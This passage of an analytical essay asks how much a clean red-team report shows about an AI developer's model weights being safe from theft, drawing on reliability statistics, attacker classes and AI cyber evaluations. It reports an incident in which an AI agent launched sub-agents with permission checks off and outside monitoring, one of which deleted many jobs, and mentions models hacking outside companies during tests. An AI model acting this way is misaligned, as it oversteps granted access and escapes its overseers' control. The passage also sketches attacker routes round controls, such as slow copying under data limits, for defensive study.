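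A contract sets the red team's effort, but a thief's effort depends on what the weights are worth. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) observes that an attacker's reward affects how much effort she is willing to make. A $10 million operation to steal the weights would cost about a twentieth of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra.

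### Methods that only one side has

RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 methods of attack probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Thieves, and states in particular, can do several things that a red team usually can't:

- They can draw on a stock of zero-days, flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. A red team may find one during an exercise, but RAND treats access to many of them as a separate capability. Its experts disagreed widely about how feasible that was.
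- They can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get one of their own people hired.
- They can break into a company that supplies the developer with software, equipment or services. A red team needs that company's permission.
- They can wait. Getting an agent hired and trusted with access to the weights could easily take longer than a 12-week exercise, however many testers the developer pays for.
- They can ignore the law. An intelligence service may also have legal cover at home and be able to intercept communications.

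Weak attackers can also use some of these methods. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated social engineering, former employees and attacks through shared software as feasible even for OC1, because these methods depend mostly on mistakes by the defender. Those ratings are for stealing research ideas, which can leak in a conversation, so they may be too high for stealing terabytes of weights.

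Testers can have advantages too, such as design documents, a foothold inside the network and help when they get stuck. Being given a foothold would have saved Positive Technologies' testers about ten days, a short delay for a thief who has a year. But getting into a much better defended developer's network might take most of that year, so a foothold there would save far more time.

Testers also lose little if defenders catch them. The organisers let CISA's team stay at the critical infrastructure organisation, but a thief would have had to start again, probably with new tools and against defenders already looking for an intruder.

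If these advantages make each week of testing worth ten weeks of a thief's work, one person-year of testing equals ten person-years of a thief's work. That is four times the effort of OC3 but only a tenth of that of OC4.

### How much more effort a target would survive

A rule from software reliability can turn this comparison into a probability. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how long a program that has never failed in testing is likely to keep working. They were concerned with software such as aircraft controls, for which regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

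In the same year, Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security in a similar way, with attackers' effort in place of hours of operation. A system that nobody attacks can run for decades without a breach, so its age is weak evidence of its security. They define effort as a combination of money, time, skill and experience, including practice on other systems. It would include NinjaLab's work on a more open device before attacking the YubiKey.

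The derivation has four steps.

1. Assume that attackers succeed at a constant rate, λ, per person-year of effort. The probability that a target survives effort T is then e^(−λT).
2. Nobody knows λ, so treat every value as equally likely before the test.
3. If the target survives T, high values of λ become less plausible. The new weight on each value is proportional to e^(−λT).
4. Average the probability of surviving a further effort A, e^(−λA), using those weights. The result is T / (T + A).

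A target that has survived one person-year of testing therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another person-year and a 1% chance of surviving a hundred. The next table applies the formula to RAND's classes. Its last column could represent ten exercises of one person-year each in which the testers failed to break in, or one such exercise in which the testers' advantages made their work ten times as productive.

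| Attacker | Effort in person-years | Chance of surviving after 1 person-year of testing | After 10 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0.01 | 99% | 99.9% |
| OC2 | 0.1 | 91% | 99% |
| OC3 | 2.5 | 29% | 80% |
| OC4 | 100 | 1% | 9% |
| OC5 | 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

These percentages show how much confidence the test alone can justify, and they are not forecasts for any actual developer. With no other evidence, a developer would need 100 person-years of testing without a successful intrusion to have even odds of withstanding a single OC4 operation. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that, without prior evidence, anyone who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failing must first watch it run that long without failing.

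Readers usually know something about a developer's defences, and the formula can count this knowledge as effort the target has already survived. If that prior effort is b, the chance of surviving becomes (b + T) / (b + T + A). A reader who trusts a developer as much as if it had already withstood ten person-years of attack would give it a 9% chance of surviving an OC4 attack before the test and a 10% chance afterwards. Almost all of that confidence comes from the prior, so the reader needs good reasons for choosing that prior.

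There is more than one way to represent knowing nothing about λ. The Jeffreys prior, used earlier as an alternative for counting clean reports, puts more weight on low values of λ, and the chance of survival becomes the square root of T / (T + A). This gives a 71% chance of surviving another person-year, instead of 50%, and a 10% chance of surviving a hundred, instead of 1%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble about the choice of prior, but point out that it can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. For OC5, the Jeffreys prior still gives less than a 2% chance.

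### Whether attackers succeed at a constant rate

The formula assumes that each person-year of effort is equally likely to succeed. Littlewood and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Attackers will probably try their most promising ideas first, so their success rate should fall over time. But they also learn about the target as they go, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel out, and Littlewood and colleagues suggested testing this by having "tame" attackers try to break into a real system.

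*An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996) describes an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers recorded what they did. Based on this and similar experiments, the paper proposes that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed, and when they do, it is mostly by luck. They then try standard attacks and succeed much more often. Once those run out, they have to invent new attacks, and their success rate falls again.

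Breaches seemed to come at a constant rate in the middle phase. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) report in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that the times between breaches were exponentially distributed, as they would be at a constant rate.

This is modest support for using the formula on an AI developer. The attackers were students, and their target was weak enough for them to breach it repeatedly. Standard attacks have probably failed against a developer with a clean report, so the later phase matters more. The experiments also timed individual breaches, whereas stealing weights takes a chain of them.

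The three phases suggest a correction to the formula. Suppose a red team tried every standard attack before its time ran out. A thief with the same skills would then have to invent a new attack. If the thief succeeds at only a tenth of the earlier rate, 100 person-years of effort count as ten in the formula, and the target's chance of surviving rises from 1% to 9%.

The opposite correction applies if the red team was still learning when the test ended. If it spent eight of its 12 weeks working out how the company's systems fit together, only the other four count as attack time. Against a thief who has already done that work and attacks for 12 weeks, the target's chance of surviving is 4 / (4 + 12), or 25%, instead of 50%.

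Software testing provides better data on what happens when a developer fixes each problem that testers find. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure increased less than fourfold, because the faults most likely to cause failures tend to show up first. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Red teams that return to the same developer should likewise find fewer new routes with each extra person-year.

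A constant rate also wrongly implies that how attackers divide up their effort doesn't matter. Under the formula, 1,000 hobbyists who spend three days each are about as dangerous as ten professionals who spend a year each, even though most of the hobbyists will try the same few tricks. Littlewood and colleagues derive this result from what they call a "very naïve approach" and go on to ask which division of effort an owner should fear most.

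The worst case is probably a large, coordinated group. If 100 people with different specialities pursue different lines of attack, they avoid repeating each other's work and are less likely to all miss the same weakness. An OC4 operation may therefore be more dangerous than we would expect from its 100 person-years of effort, even without methods forbidden to testers.

### When some targets have no open route

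Under the formula, a target's chance of surviving shrinks towards zero as the attacker's effort grows, so enough effort would eventually breach any target. Littlewood and colleagues question this because they think an attacker could plausibly believe that even unlimited effort might not produce a breach.

Suppose some share of targets have no route open to attackers with the red team's means. For the rest, suppose λ varies widely around an average of ten successes per person-year, so a one-person-year exercise finds 91% of open routes. After a clean report, a target's chance of surviving further attacks by people similar to the red team is as follows.

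| Further effort in person-years | No target is free of routes | 1% of targets have no route | 10% of targets have no route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 0.04% | 10% | 55% |

If 10% of targets have no route in, thirty times as much effort makes almost no difference, because 100 person-years would already find nearly every open route. The thief's chance of failing is then close to the posterior probability that no route exists. Bayes' rule gives the same number directly. Failure by a red team with d = 0.91 has a likelihood ratio of 11, which raises a 10% prior to 55%. For a very persistent thief, the prior share of secure targets matters far more than the exact amount of effort.

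The 55% applies only to thieves who are limited to the red team's methods. If the rules forbid bribes, the team's effort T on bribery is zero, and the effort formula gives the target no chance of surviving any bribery attempt, however weak. That result is an artifact of assuming total ignorance, since such an exercise provides no evidence about bribery either way. Littlewood and colleagues also note that a bribe takes almost no time. Its chance of success depends on its size, so person-years are the wrong measure of it anyway.

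### How a result ages

The red team attacks the company as it is during the exercise. Afterwards the company hires people, installs software and connects new machines, and any of these changes can open a route for a real attacker.

If a new route opens with probability q each month, the chance that none has opened after m months is (1 − q)^m. Multiplying this by the probability that the weights were secure at the time of the test gives the probability that they are still secure. The 73% in the earlier example falls after a year to 57% if q is 2%, 39% if q is 5%, and 21% if q is 10%.

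Nobody publishes q for AI developers, and it surely varies. A developer could roughly estimate it from how often its own staff discover serious new openings like the web shell that CISA's team found at the infrastructure organisation.

The formula ignores routes that the developer closes. Suppose that q is 5% and that a developer with any open routes has a 5% chance each month of closing them all. The probability of security then falls from 73% to 56% after a year, instead of to 39%. In the long run it settles at 50% whatever its starting value, so the old clean report becomes irrelevant and confidence depends only on how quickly routes open and close.

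Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing a fault can introduce another, and that confidence in a fix comes from running the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. If a developer replaces its system for approving access to the weights after an exercise, the weeks the red team spent attacking the old system are not evidence about the security of the new one, though the weeks it spent on unchanged parts of the network are still evidence about those parts.

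A constant q also leaves out changes on the attackers' side. A new hacking technique can open routes into thousands of companies on the same day, even if none of them has changed anything. In December 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, a news item from the security company fromIT, the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

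### AI and the cost of an attack

The NCSC was responding to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures how well AI models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

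AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously solved that range, which is based on industrial equipment.

Both ranges were easier targets than a leading AI developer. They had no defenders, the models began with access to the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

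By December AISI had a harder test, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test was a range with stronger security controls, for which AISI consulted the NCSC. Its builders had not deliberately planted any route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both OpenAI models, solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, failed every time.

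This result is especially relevant to red teams because the builders of Zero Energy hadn't planted a route for the models to find, as they would have in an ordinary range. The models found routes that the builders hadn't intended, as a thief would have to do at a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same performance. The range was also a simulation, so success there doesn't show that the models could get terabytes of weights past a developer's staff and its limits on outgoing data.

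It is less clear how much money this saves an attacker. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a secondhand summary of AISI's earlier results, gives a cost of about £65 per attempt at The Last Ones for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in February 2026. At that price, the $10,000 that RAND allots to an OC2 attacker would pay for over a hundred attempts, but the model completed only about half of the steps on average.

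A stronger model may cost more. If an attempt cost ten times as much and three in ten succeeded, each success would cost about £2,200, or roughly 20 hours of an expert's time at £100 an hour. The larger change may be in who can attack. RAND defined its attacker classes on the assumption that expertise comes from people, who are scarce, but an attacker can now rent some of that expertise as an AI model and run many copies at once.

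Extra spending on a model also brings diminishing returns. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in an attempt. Each doubling of computing power added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau observed. An attacker with a large budget can keep making progress, but each further step costs more, which is another departure from the formula's constant rate.

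Newer models have improved faster than spending alone would explain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The estimates rest on few long tasks, and the longest takes a person only 12 hours, so AISI could no longer measure the best models precisely.

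*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that the latest models are in line with long-term trends and do not represent a sudden jump. It cites researchers who in early 2025 correctly forecast the next year's scores on a software engineering test, though that test did not measure hacking. Even a steady trend with a doubling time of a few months would make last year's clean report obsolete.

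Companies that run AI models can restrict their use for hacking, but thieves can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. In 2025, according to AISI, these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on its tests. The gap has since narrowed, although AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the latest jumps in capability. A developer should probably not count on more than a few months between the first model that can perform an attack and the first that a criminal can use freely.

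The effort formula can account for attacks becoming cheaper. If AI makes a thief's budget go k times as far as it did when the red team tested, the chance of surviving becomes T / (T + kA). Suppose k doubled every 4.7 months. After a year it would be almost 6, and the chance of surviving an attack with the same budget as the test would fall from 50% to 15%, even if nothing had changed at the company. AISI measured the length of tasks, not their price, so this only illustrates how quickly a test result could become outdated.

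Testers can use the same models. In a two-week project, AISI had several models search for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. If AI multiplies the work of testers and thieves equally, k cancels out and a new exercise brings the chance back to 50%. This requires the new team to use current models, but a developer may well forbid testers to run an autonomous AI agent near the machines that serve its customers. A thief has no reason to limit its use of AI in this way.

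## Applying the reasoning to an AI developer

Rapid7, Positive Technologies and government testers have published success rates, but none for attempts to steal model weights. A reader interpreting a clean report from an AI developer therefore has to start from tests of utilities, government departments and ordinary companies, then adjust for how an AI developer differs from them. Anthropic has published enough about its defences to serve as an example.

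### Whether the published rates carry over

At most organisations, whoever controls the domain can read nearly everything, but a developer can put further barriers around its weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that protect the weights of its most capable models. The table compares some of them with methods that worked for CISA's red teams. The last column is speculative.

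| What worked for CISA's teams | Anthropic's control | How a thief might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Employees ran malicious files | Employees' devices run only approved software | Misuse approved software, as CISA's team did with a device-management tool |
| A file of readable passwords opened administrator accounts | Staff log in with hardware keys | Target automated accounts, which can't use a physical key |
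| The team stole an administrator's open session | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Stay on the administrator's computer and steal the next session |
| Control of the domain opened the most sensitive servers | Separate networks, and a second person's approval for access to weights | Fool the second person, or find an unguarded copy |
| A gigabyte of mock data left unnoticed | Limits on the rate of outbound data | Copy slowly |

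Another control rejects privileged commands that come from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. This would stop a thief who stole a login and used it from home. But the list of approved locations has to be short, because an attacker may be able to rent a cloud address that the target trusts, as CISA's team did in 2022.

The limits on outbound data could matter most, because they give weak detection many chances to work. If a thief can send out 10 gigabytes a day without exceeding the limit, copying one terabyte takes 100 days. Defenders with a 1% chance of noticing each day would catch the thief before the end 63% of the time, and with a 5% daily chance they would almost always do so. This assumes that each day's chance of detection is independent of the others. If the monitoring tool doesn't cover the channel the thief is using, it will miss the traffic every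 day.

It is uncertain how completely these controls apply. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the company's next steps, so some exceptions or bypasses existed at the time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company's second risk report, in August 2026, again listed ten controls but withheld caveats on six without identifying which ones. There are good reasons to hide such details from thieves, but readers also can't tell how large the gaps are.

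In other respects an AI developer is harder to defend than most of the organisations in the published surveys, partly because it is growing fast. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it concluded in early April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It was adding infrastructure quickly, its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that its older access controls and monitoring could not handle, and its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

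Anthropic responded by moving roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. These changes probably made theft harder. They were also substantial enough that findings from a 2025 red-team attack would be weak evidence about Anthropic's current security.

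Developers also keep their weights in many places. Anthropic's February report lists its own services and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the ways customers use its main models. A thief needs an open route into only one environment that holds a copy. If there are four such environments, each with an independent 80% chance of being secure, the chance that all four are secure is 41%. A test that proved one of them secure would raise this to only 51%. In practice the environments share many controls, so the chance that all four are secure should be higher than 41%, but it can't exceed 80%.

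An AI developer's new computing sites may be less secure than its old ones. According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic expects its attack surface to grow as it brings computing capacity online at providers whose security is uneven. A company that rents machines as fast as it can find them has less choice about who hosts them than a bank that runs its own data centre.

A red team's success rate against model weights is probably well below its 67% to 76% rate for taking over a domain from inside. A failed attempt is therefore less surprising, which makes it weaker evidence that the weights are secure. The controls may also leave open routes that take unusual skill to find. If so, the team is less likely to find a route even when one exists, and its failure is weaker evidence still.

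### What developers disclose

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had used red-team exercises to find gaps in its controls. It also promised to keep engaging "world-class penetration testers and security red teamers" to look for weaknesses that could expose the weights. But Anthropic did not say how many exercises it had run or describe their length, starting position, objective or results, so a reader can't tell whether any team tried to copy the weights out or succeeded. The appendix on weight security in the February 2026 report lists controls but no intrusion tests.

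Anthropic has disclosed more about a different kind of test. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Readers don't know who tested the security of the weights, for how long or with what broad result.

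Anthropic is much clearer about which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The protection it applies to the weights, called ASL-3, covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights. It also covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excludes states that target it specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", who have or can request access to the systems that process weights.

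The exclusions remained in both 2026 reports. In February, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to the security blog, it added in August that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its rivals are no better, but it was also admitting its own weakness. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this level of protection is no longer enough, because the theft of Anthropic's unreleased model, which is more capable than Mythos 5, would be extremely bad.

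If Anthropic announced that a red team had failed to reach its model weights, readers could not reasonably treat that failure as evidence that a state would also fail, and Anthropic does not claim that a state would.

People disagree even about who counts as an insider. On the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that people at Google, Amazon and Microsoft have physical access to machines that process Anthropic's weights. Habryka estimated that if Anthropic counts them as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that outside readers had assumed. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and guessed that those who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to copy the weights out.

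Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, and others in the discussion thought even that was far too high. The dispute matters because, if the definition of an insider is unclear, readers can't tell whether a clean report is evidence about a cloud provider's technicians. Anthropic says it extends its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment, and it requires partners to have their own controls, including penetration testing. It has not said whether a single exercise ever covered the whole route through a partner to the weights.

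According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, some developers commit to securing their weights against organised criminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The review also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. If a developer has made no public security commitments, readers have to guess which attackers it was trying to stop before they can judge what a failed intrusion attempt shows.

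### What the absence of known thefts shows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The one or two leaks that RAND reports don't contradict this if a leak by someone who already had the file doesn't count as theft. The October 2026 break-ins at Fireworks, which exposed some customers' unfinished weights, weaken this record of no confirmed thefts. But nothing suggests that these weights belonged to a leading developer's main model.

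This record resembles a clean report. Thieves may have tried to take the weights and failed, or they may have succeeded without anyone finding out. The lack of a publicly known theft is strong evidence of security only if a theft would probably have become public, and nobody has measured that probability.

A break-in becomes public only if the victim notices it and someone discloses it, and there is reason to doubt both. In early 2023, an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology, but doesn't appear to have reached its algorithms or training data. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of the break-in only from press reports the following year, as ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) describes. If a company can keep a break-in quiet for a year, the lack of announcements is weak evidence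 that none has happened.

A missing control can also go unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, filters Anthropic believed were running on its models did not run on traffic from contractors who rated the models' answers. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log that would have recorded what they caught. This was a failure of safeguards on the use of a model, and no weights left the company. But it shows how one mistake can disable both a control and the means of noticing its absence.

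In another incident that Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other agents with their permission checks turned off, outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion, but a thief would copy the weights without deleting anything.

The absence of publicly known thefts may be only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer would notice half of all thefts and that half of those it noticed would become public. A single theft would then have a 25% chance of becoming public. A reader who had put the chance of one past theft at 20% should lower it to 16% after hearing of none. Silence is stronger evidence against frequent theft, because five separate thefts would have only a 24% chance of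 all staying secret.

Even proof that nobody has stolen the weights would not show that they are secure, because capable thieves may not have tried. Until recently they had easier options. A rival can learn a good deal from a model through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic expects its countermeasures against distillation, along with stricter checks on customers, to make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. The absence of thefts while distillation was easy is therefore weak evidence that the weights will be safe once it becomes hard.

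Many reported AI "leaks" don't involve model weights. In April 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described reports that outsiders had gained access to the model by guessing its location. According to Anthropic's August report, which appears to cover the same incident, contractors at data-labelling companies instead exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key, which let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They could send it questions but had no access to its weights. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the incident.

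A month earlier, nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents had been open to anyone because its publishing software made uploaded files public by default. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* doesn't mention weights among them. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI models from both developers also hacked outside companies in 2026 during tests of the models' abilities, but no models were stolen in these attacks.

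This evidence does not raise the probability of a past theft by much. But the outsiders got in through a contractor's platform and the documents leaked through a default setting, so a developer's most guarded file may be less well protected than the developer believes.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer announces that an expert red team tried to copy its weights out and failed. The inputs below are guesses, so the results illustrate the method and are not estimates for any real company.

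- **The chance that the weights were secure against a team like the testers is 30%.** As a rough check, Positive Technologies' testers reached important confidential information in 64% of their projects, so at most 36% of those clients can have been secure against them. The developer gets credit for its extra controls and loses some for its rapid growth and its many clouds.
- **The chance that they were secure against a state is 2%.** Anthropic says no leading developer has reached that standard, and Gekker and colleagues call securing weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. Even 2% may be generous.
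- **The team's detection chance, d, is 0.6.** Combined with the 30% prior, this implies that such teams would succeed 42% of the time. That falls between the one CISA exercise in three that reached the most sensitive systems and Positive Technologies' 64%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers like this one, 300 have weights that are secure against the team, and 20 of those 300 are also secure against a state. The other 700 each have a route that the team could use. The team finds the route at 420 of them and misses it at 280, so 580 developers (300 + 280) receive clean reports.

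Of those 580, 300 (52%) are secure against similar teams, but only 20 (3.4%) are secure against a state. The clean report has raised the probability of security against similar teams by 22 percentage points, and the probability of security against a state by less than 1.5 points.

A better team would raise the second figure only slightly. Even if the testers never missed a route, so that only the 300 secure developers received clean reports, 20 out of 300 is just 6.7%. The remaining doubt is about methods that a state has but the test did not cover.

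Criminal gangs are harder to compare with the testers, because a gang may be less skilled but free to bribe people. Suppose that 40% of the developers that are secure against the team are also secure against the gang, and that the gang lacks the skill or the bribes to get into 20% of the rest, whether or not the team found a way in. On these assumptions, 26% of all the developers are secure against the gang, compared with 30% of those with clean reports. A clean report from an exercise that excluded bribery therefore raises confidence that a developer is secure against the gang by only four percentage points.

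The result also becomes weaker evidence of security over time. If a new route opens with a 5% chance each month, only 54% of the secure developers are still secure after a year. The 52% falls to 28%, below the starting 30%, and the figure for a state falls from 3.4% to 1.9%.

The old report still has some value at that point. By the same reasoning, an untested developer would have fallen from 30% to 16%, so the test still makes a difference of 12 points. The calculation is pessimistic because it ignores the routes that developers close. If they close routes just fast enough to keep untested developers at 30% on average, the tested developer's figure after a year is 39%. Anthropic's statement that its exposure was growing faster than its defences suggests that the pessimistic version was closer to the truth in early 2026. Its later effort to close routes may have reversed that.

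The next table changes one input at a time and gives the probability that the weights are secure against a team like the testers.

| Input changed | Just after the clean report | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 28% |
| Prior of 10% instead of 30% | 22% | 12% |
| Prior of 60% | 79% | 43% |
| Detection chance of 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 38% | 21% |
| Detection chance of 0.9 | 81% | 44% |
| Monthly chance of a new route of 2% instead of 5% | 52% | 41% |
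| Monthly chance of a new route of 10% | 52% | 15% |

Over these ranges, the prior has the largest effect on a reader's confidence. Varying it changes that confidence by 57 points just after the report, compared with 43 for the detection chance. Two careful people who read the same clean report can therefore disagree widely about whether the weights are secure if they disagreed before the test.

The detection chance, d, has the largest effect on how much the report should change their minds. Starting from a prior of 30%, a clean report adds 8 points if d is 0.3, 22 points if it is 0.6 and 51 points if it is 0.9. Changing the prior while keeping d at 0.6 makes much less difference. The report then adds 12 points to a prior of 10% and 19 points to a prior of 60%. The detection chance is also easier for the developer to influence, since it can hire a stronger team, give the team more time and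 let them see the design.

A 10% chance that the exercise could not have succeeded whatever the defences lowers the 52% only to 48%, whereas it cut the earlier example's 73% to 31%. The effect is smaller here because the team misses 40% of open routes, compared with 2% in the earlier example, so it could easily have missed an open route even in a genuine exercise.

For an attack by a state, the answer depends much more on the prior than on d. With d at 0.6, a prior of 0.5% becomes 0.9%, and a prior of 10% becomes 17%. With the prior at 2%, raising d from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the answer only from 2.5% to 5.4%. A reader who worries mainly about foreign intelligence services would learn more from evidence about the developer's staff vetting, suppliers and physical data-centre security than from another failed intrusion of the same kind.

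## What a clean report must state to count as evidence

The estimates for an AI developer relied on guesses because developers publish so little about their intrusion tests. Buyers of safes and security chips have a similar problem, since they can't tell by looking at a product how well it would withstand an attack. Laboratories in both industries therefore certify how much effort a product can withstand.

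### How laboratories rate safes

UL, an American product-testing organisation, rates burglary-resistant safes by having skilled people try to break into them. A safe earns a TL-15 rating if two testers fail to get in within 15 minutes, and a TL-30 rating if they fail within 30. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, the testers have the safe's drawings, and the clock runs only while they are using tools. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches.

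Testers use common mechanical and electrical hand tools for a TL-15 rating, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. Neither TL-15 nor TL-30 covers torches or explosives. UL (2009) lists tougher classes, up to one that covers tools, torches and explosives. Testers attack only the door and front face for TL-15 and TL-30, but they also attack the body for classes whose names end in "X6". An ordinary TL-30 rating is therefore still correct if a burglar cuts through the back of the safe.

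A TL-30 rating means that a safe withstood testers' attempts to open it for 30 minutes, so burglars with more time may still get in. A shop whose guards arrive within 20 minutes of an alarm can rely on the rating against burglars with the testers' skills and tools, but a shop left empty all weekend can't. Limits on outbound data also give an AI developer time to respond.

Standards for other kinds of forced entry rely on much the same details. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) names three factors that decide whether attackers get into a building within a given time: their tools, their number and the sophistication of the attack. The essay *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories* proposes rating computer security the way UL rates safes, with specialists attacking products for money and fame.

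However, safes are easier to rate than companies, because UL's result applies to every safe built to the same design, while each AI developer is unique and keeps changing. The TL ratings also cover only forced entry. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) examines covert and surreptitious opening as well, in which a thief gets in without leaving obvious damage. Someone stealing model weights would much prefer to work that way.

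### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria is the certification standard under which about 80 evaluations missed the YubiKey flaw. Its evaluators look for ways to attack a product and score how difficult each would be, using five factors from the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Easiest for the attacker | In between | Hardest |
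|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to two months: 7 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Critical secrets: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several custom-built tools: 9 |

The evaluators add up the points. If one expert (6) needs two months (7), some restricted documents (3), unlimited access (0) and standard equipment (0), the attack scores 16. An attack that scores from 14 to 19 requires an attacker of "moderate" potential, so a product with this weakness can resist only attackers at the two lower levels, "basic" and "enhanced-basic". To earn the top level of resistance, a product must have no workable attack that scores below 25.

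*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, applies the same kind of scoring to tamper-resistant hardware.

Scoring a failed red-team exercise in the same way would describe how hard the team tried. Several kinds of expert (8) working for 12 weeks (10) with restricted documents (3) would add up to 21, which Common Criteria classes as a "high" attack. But the team tried only some of the possible attacks at that level, so its failure doesn't show that every 21-point attack would fail. Readers still need to know how likely the team was to find an open route.

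Other evaluators fix the effort in advance. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard, defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work needed for each task. A red-team contract is closer to this approach, because the client buys a set amount of effort and the testers work within it.

### Eight details to include

A red-team report should include the same kinds of details that support a safe's rating, plus a few more because companies change and testers must obey rules. Each detail helps a reader estimate one of the quantities in the earlier calculations.

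| Detail | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|
| Objective | Which success rate (r) to use, since the rate for taking over a domain is too high for a guarded file |
| Starting position | Which attackers the result applies to, and which success rate is comparable |
| Person-hours | How much effort the target survived (T) |
| Testers' skills and record | How likely they were to find an open route (d) |
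| Methods allowed | Which routes the test couldn't cover, so that d was zero for them |
| Furthest point reached | Whether the team was capable enough for its failure to count |
| Why the attempt ended | Which likelihood ratio to use: in the earlier example, 10 if controls blocked every route, but one third if time ran out with a route open |
| Date | How much to discount for new routes (q) and cheaper attacks (k) |

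A developer could fit all eight into a short statement. This one is invented:

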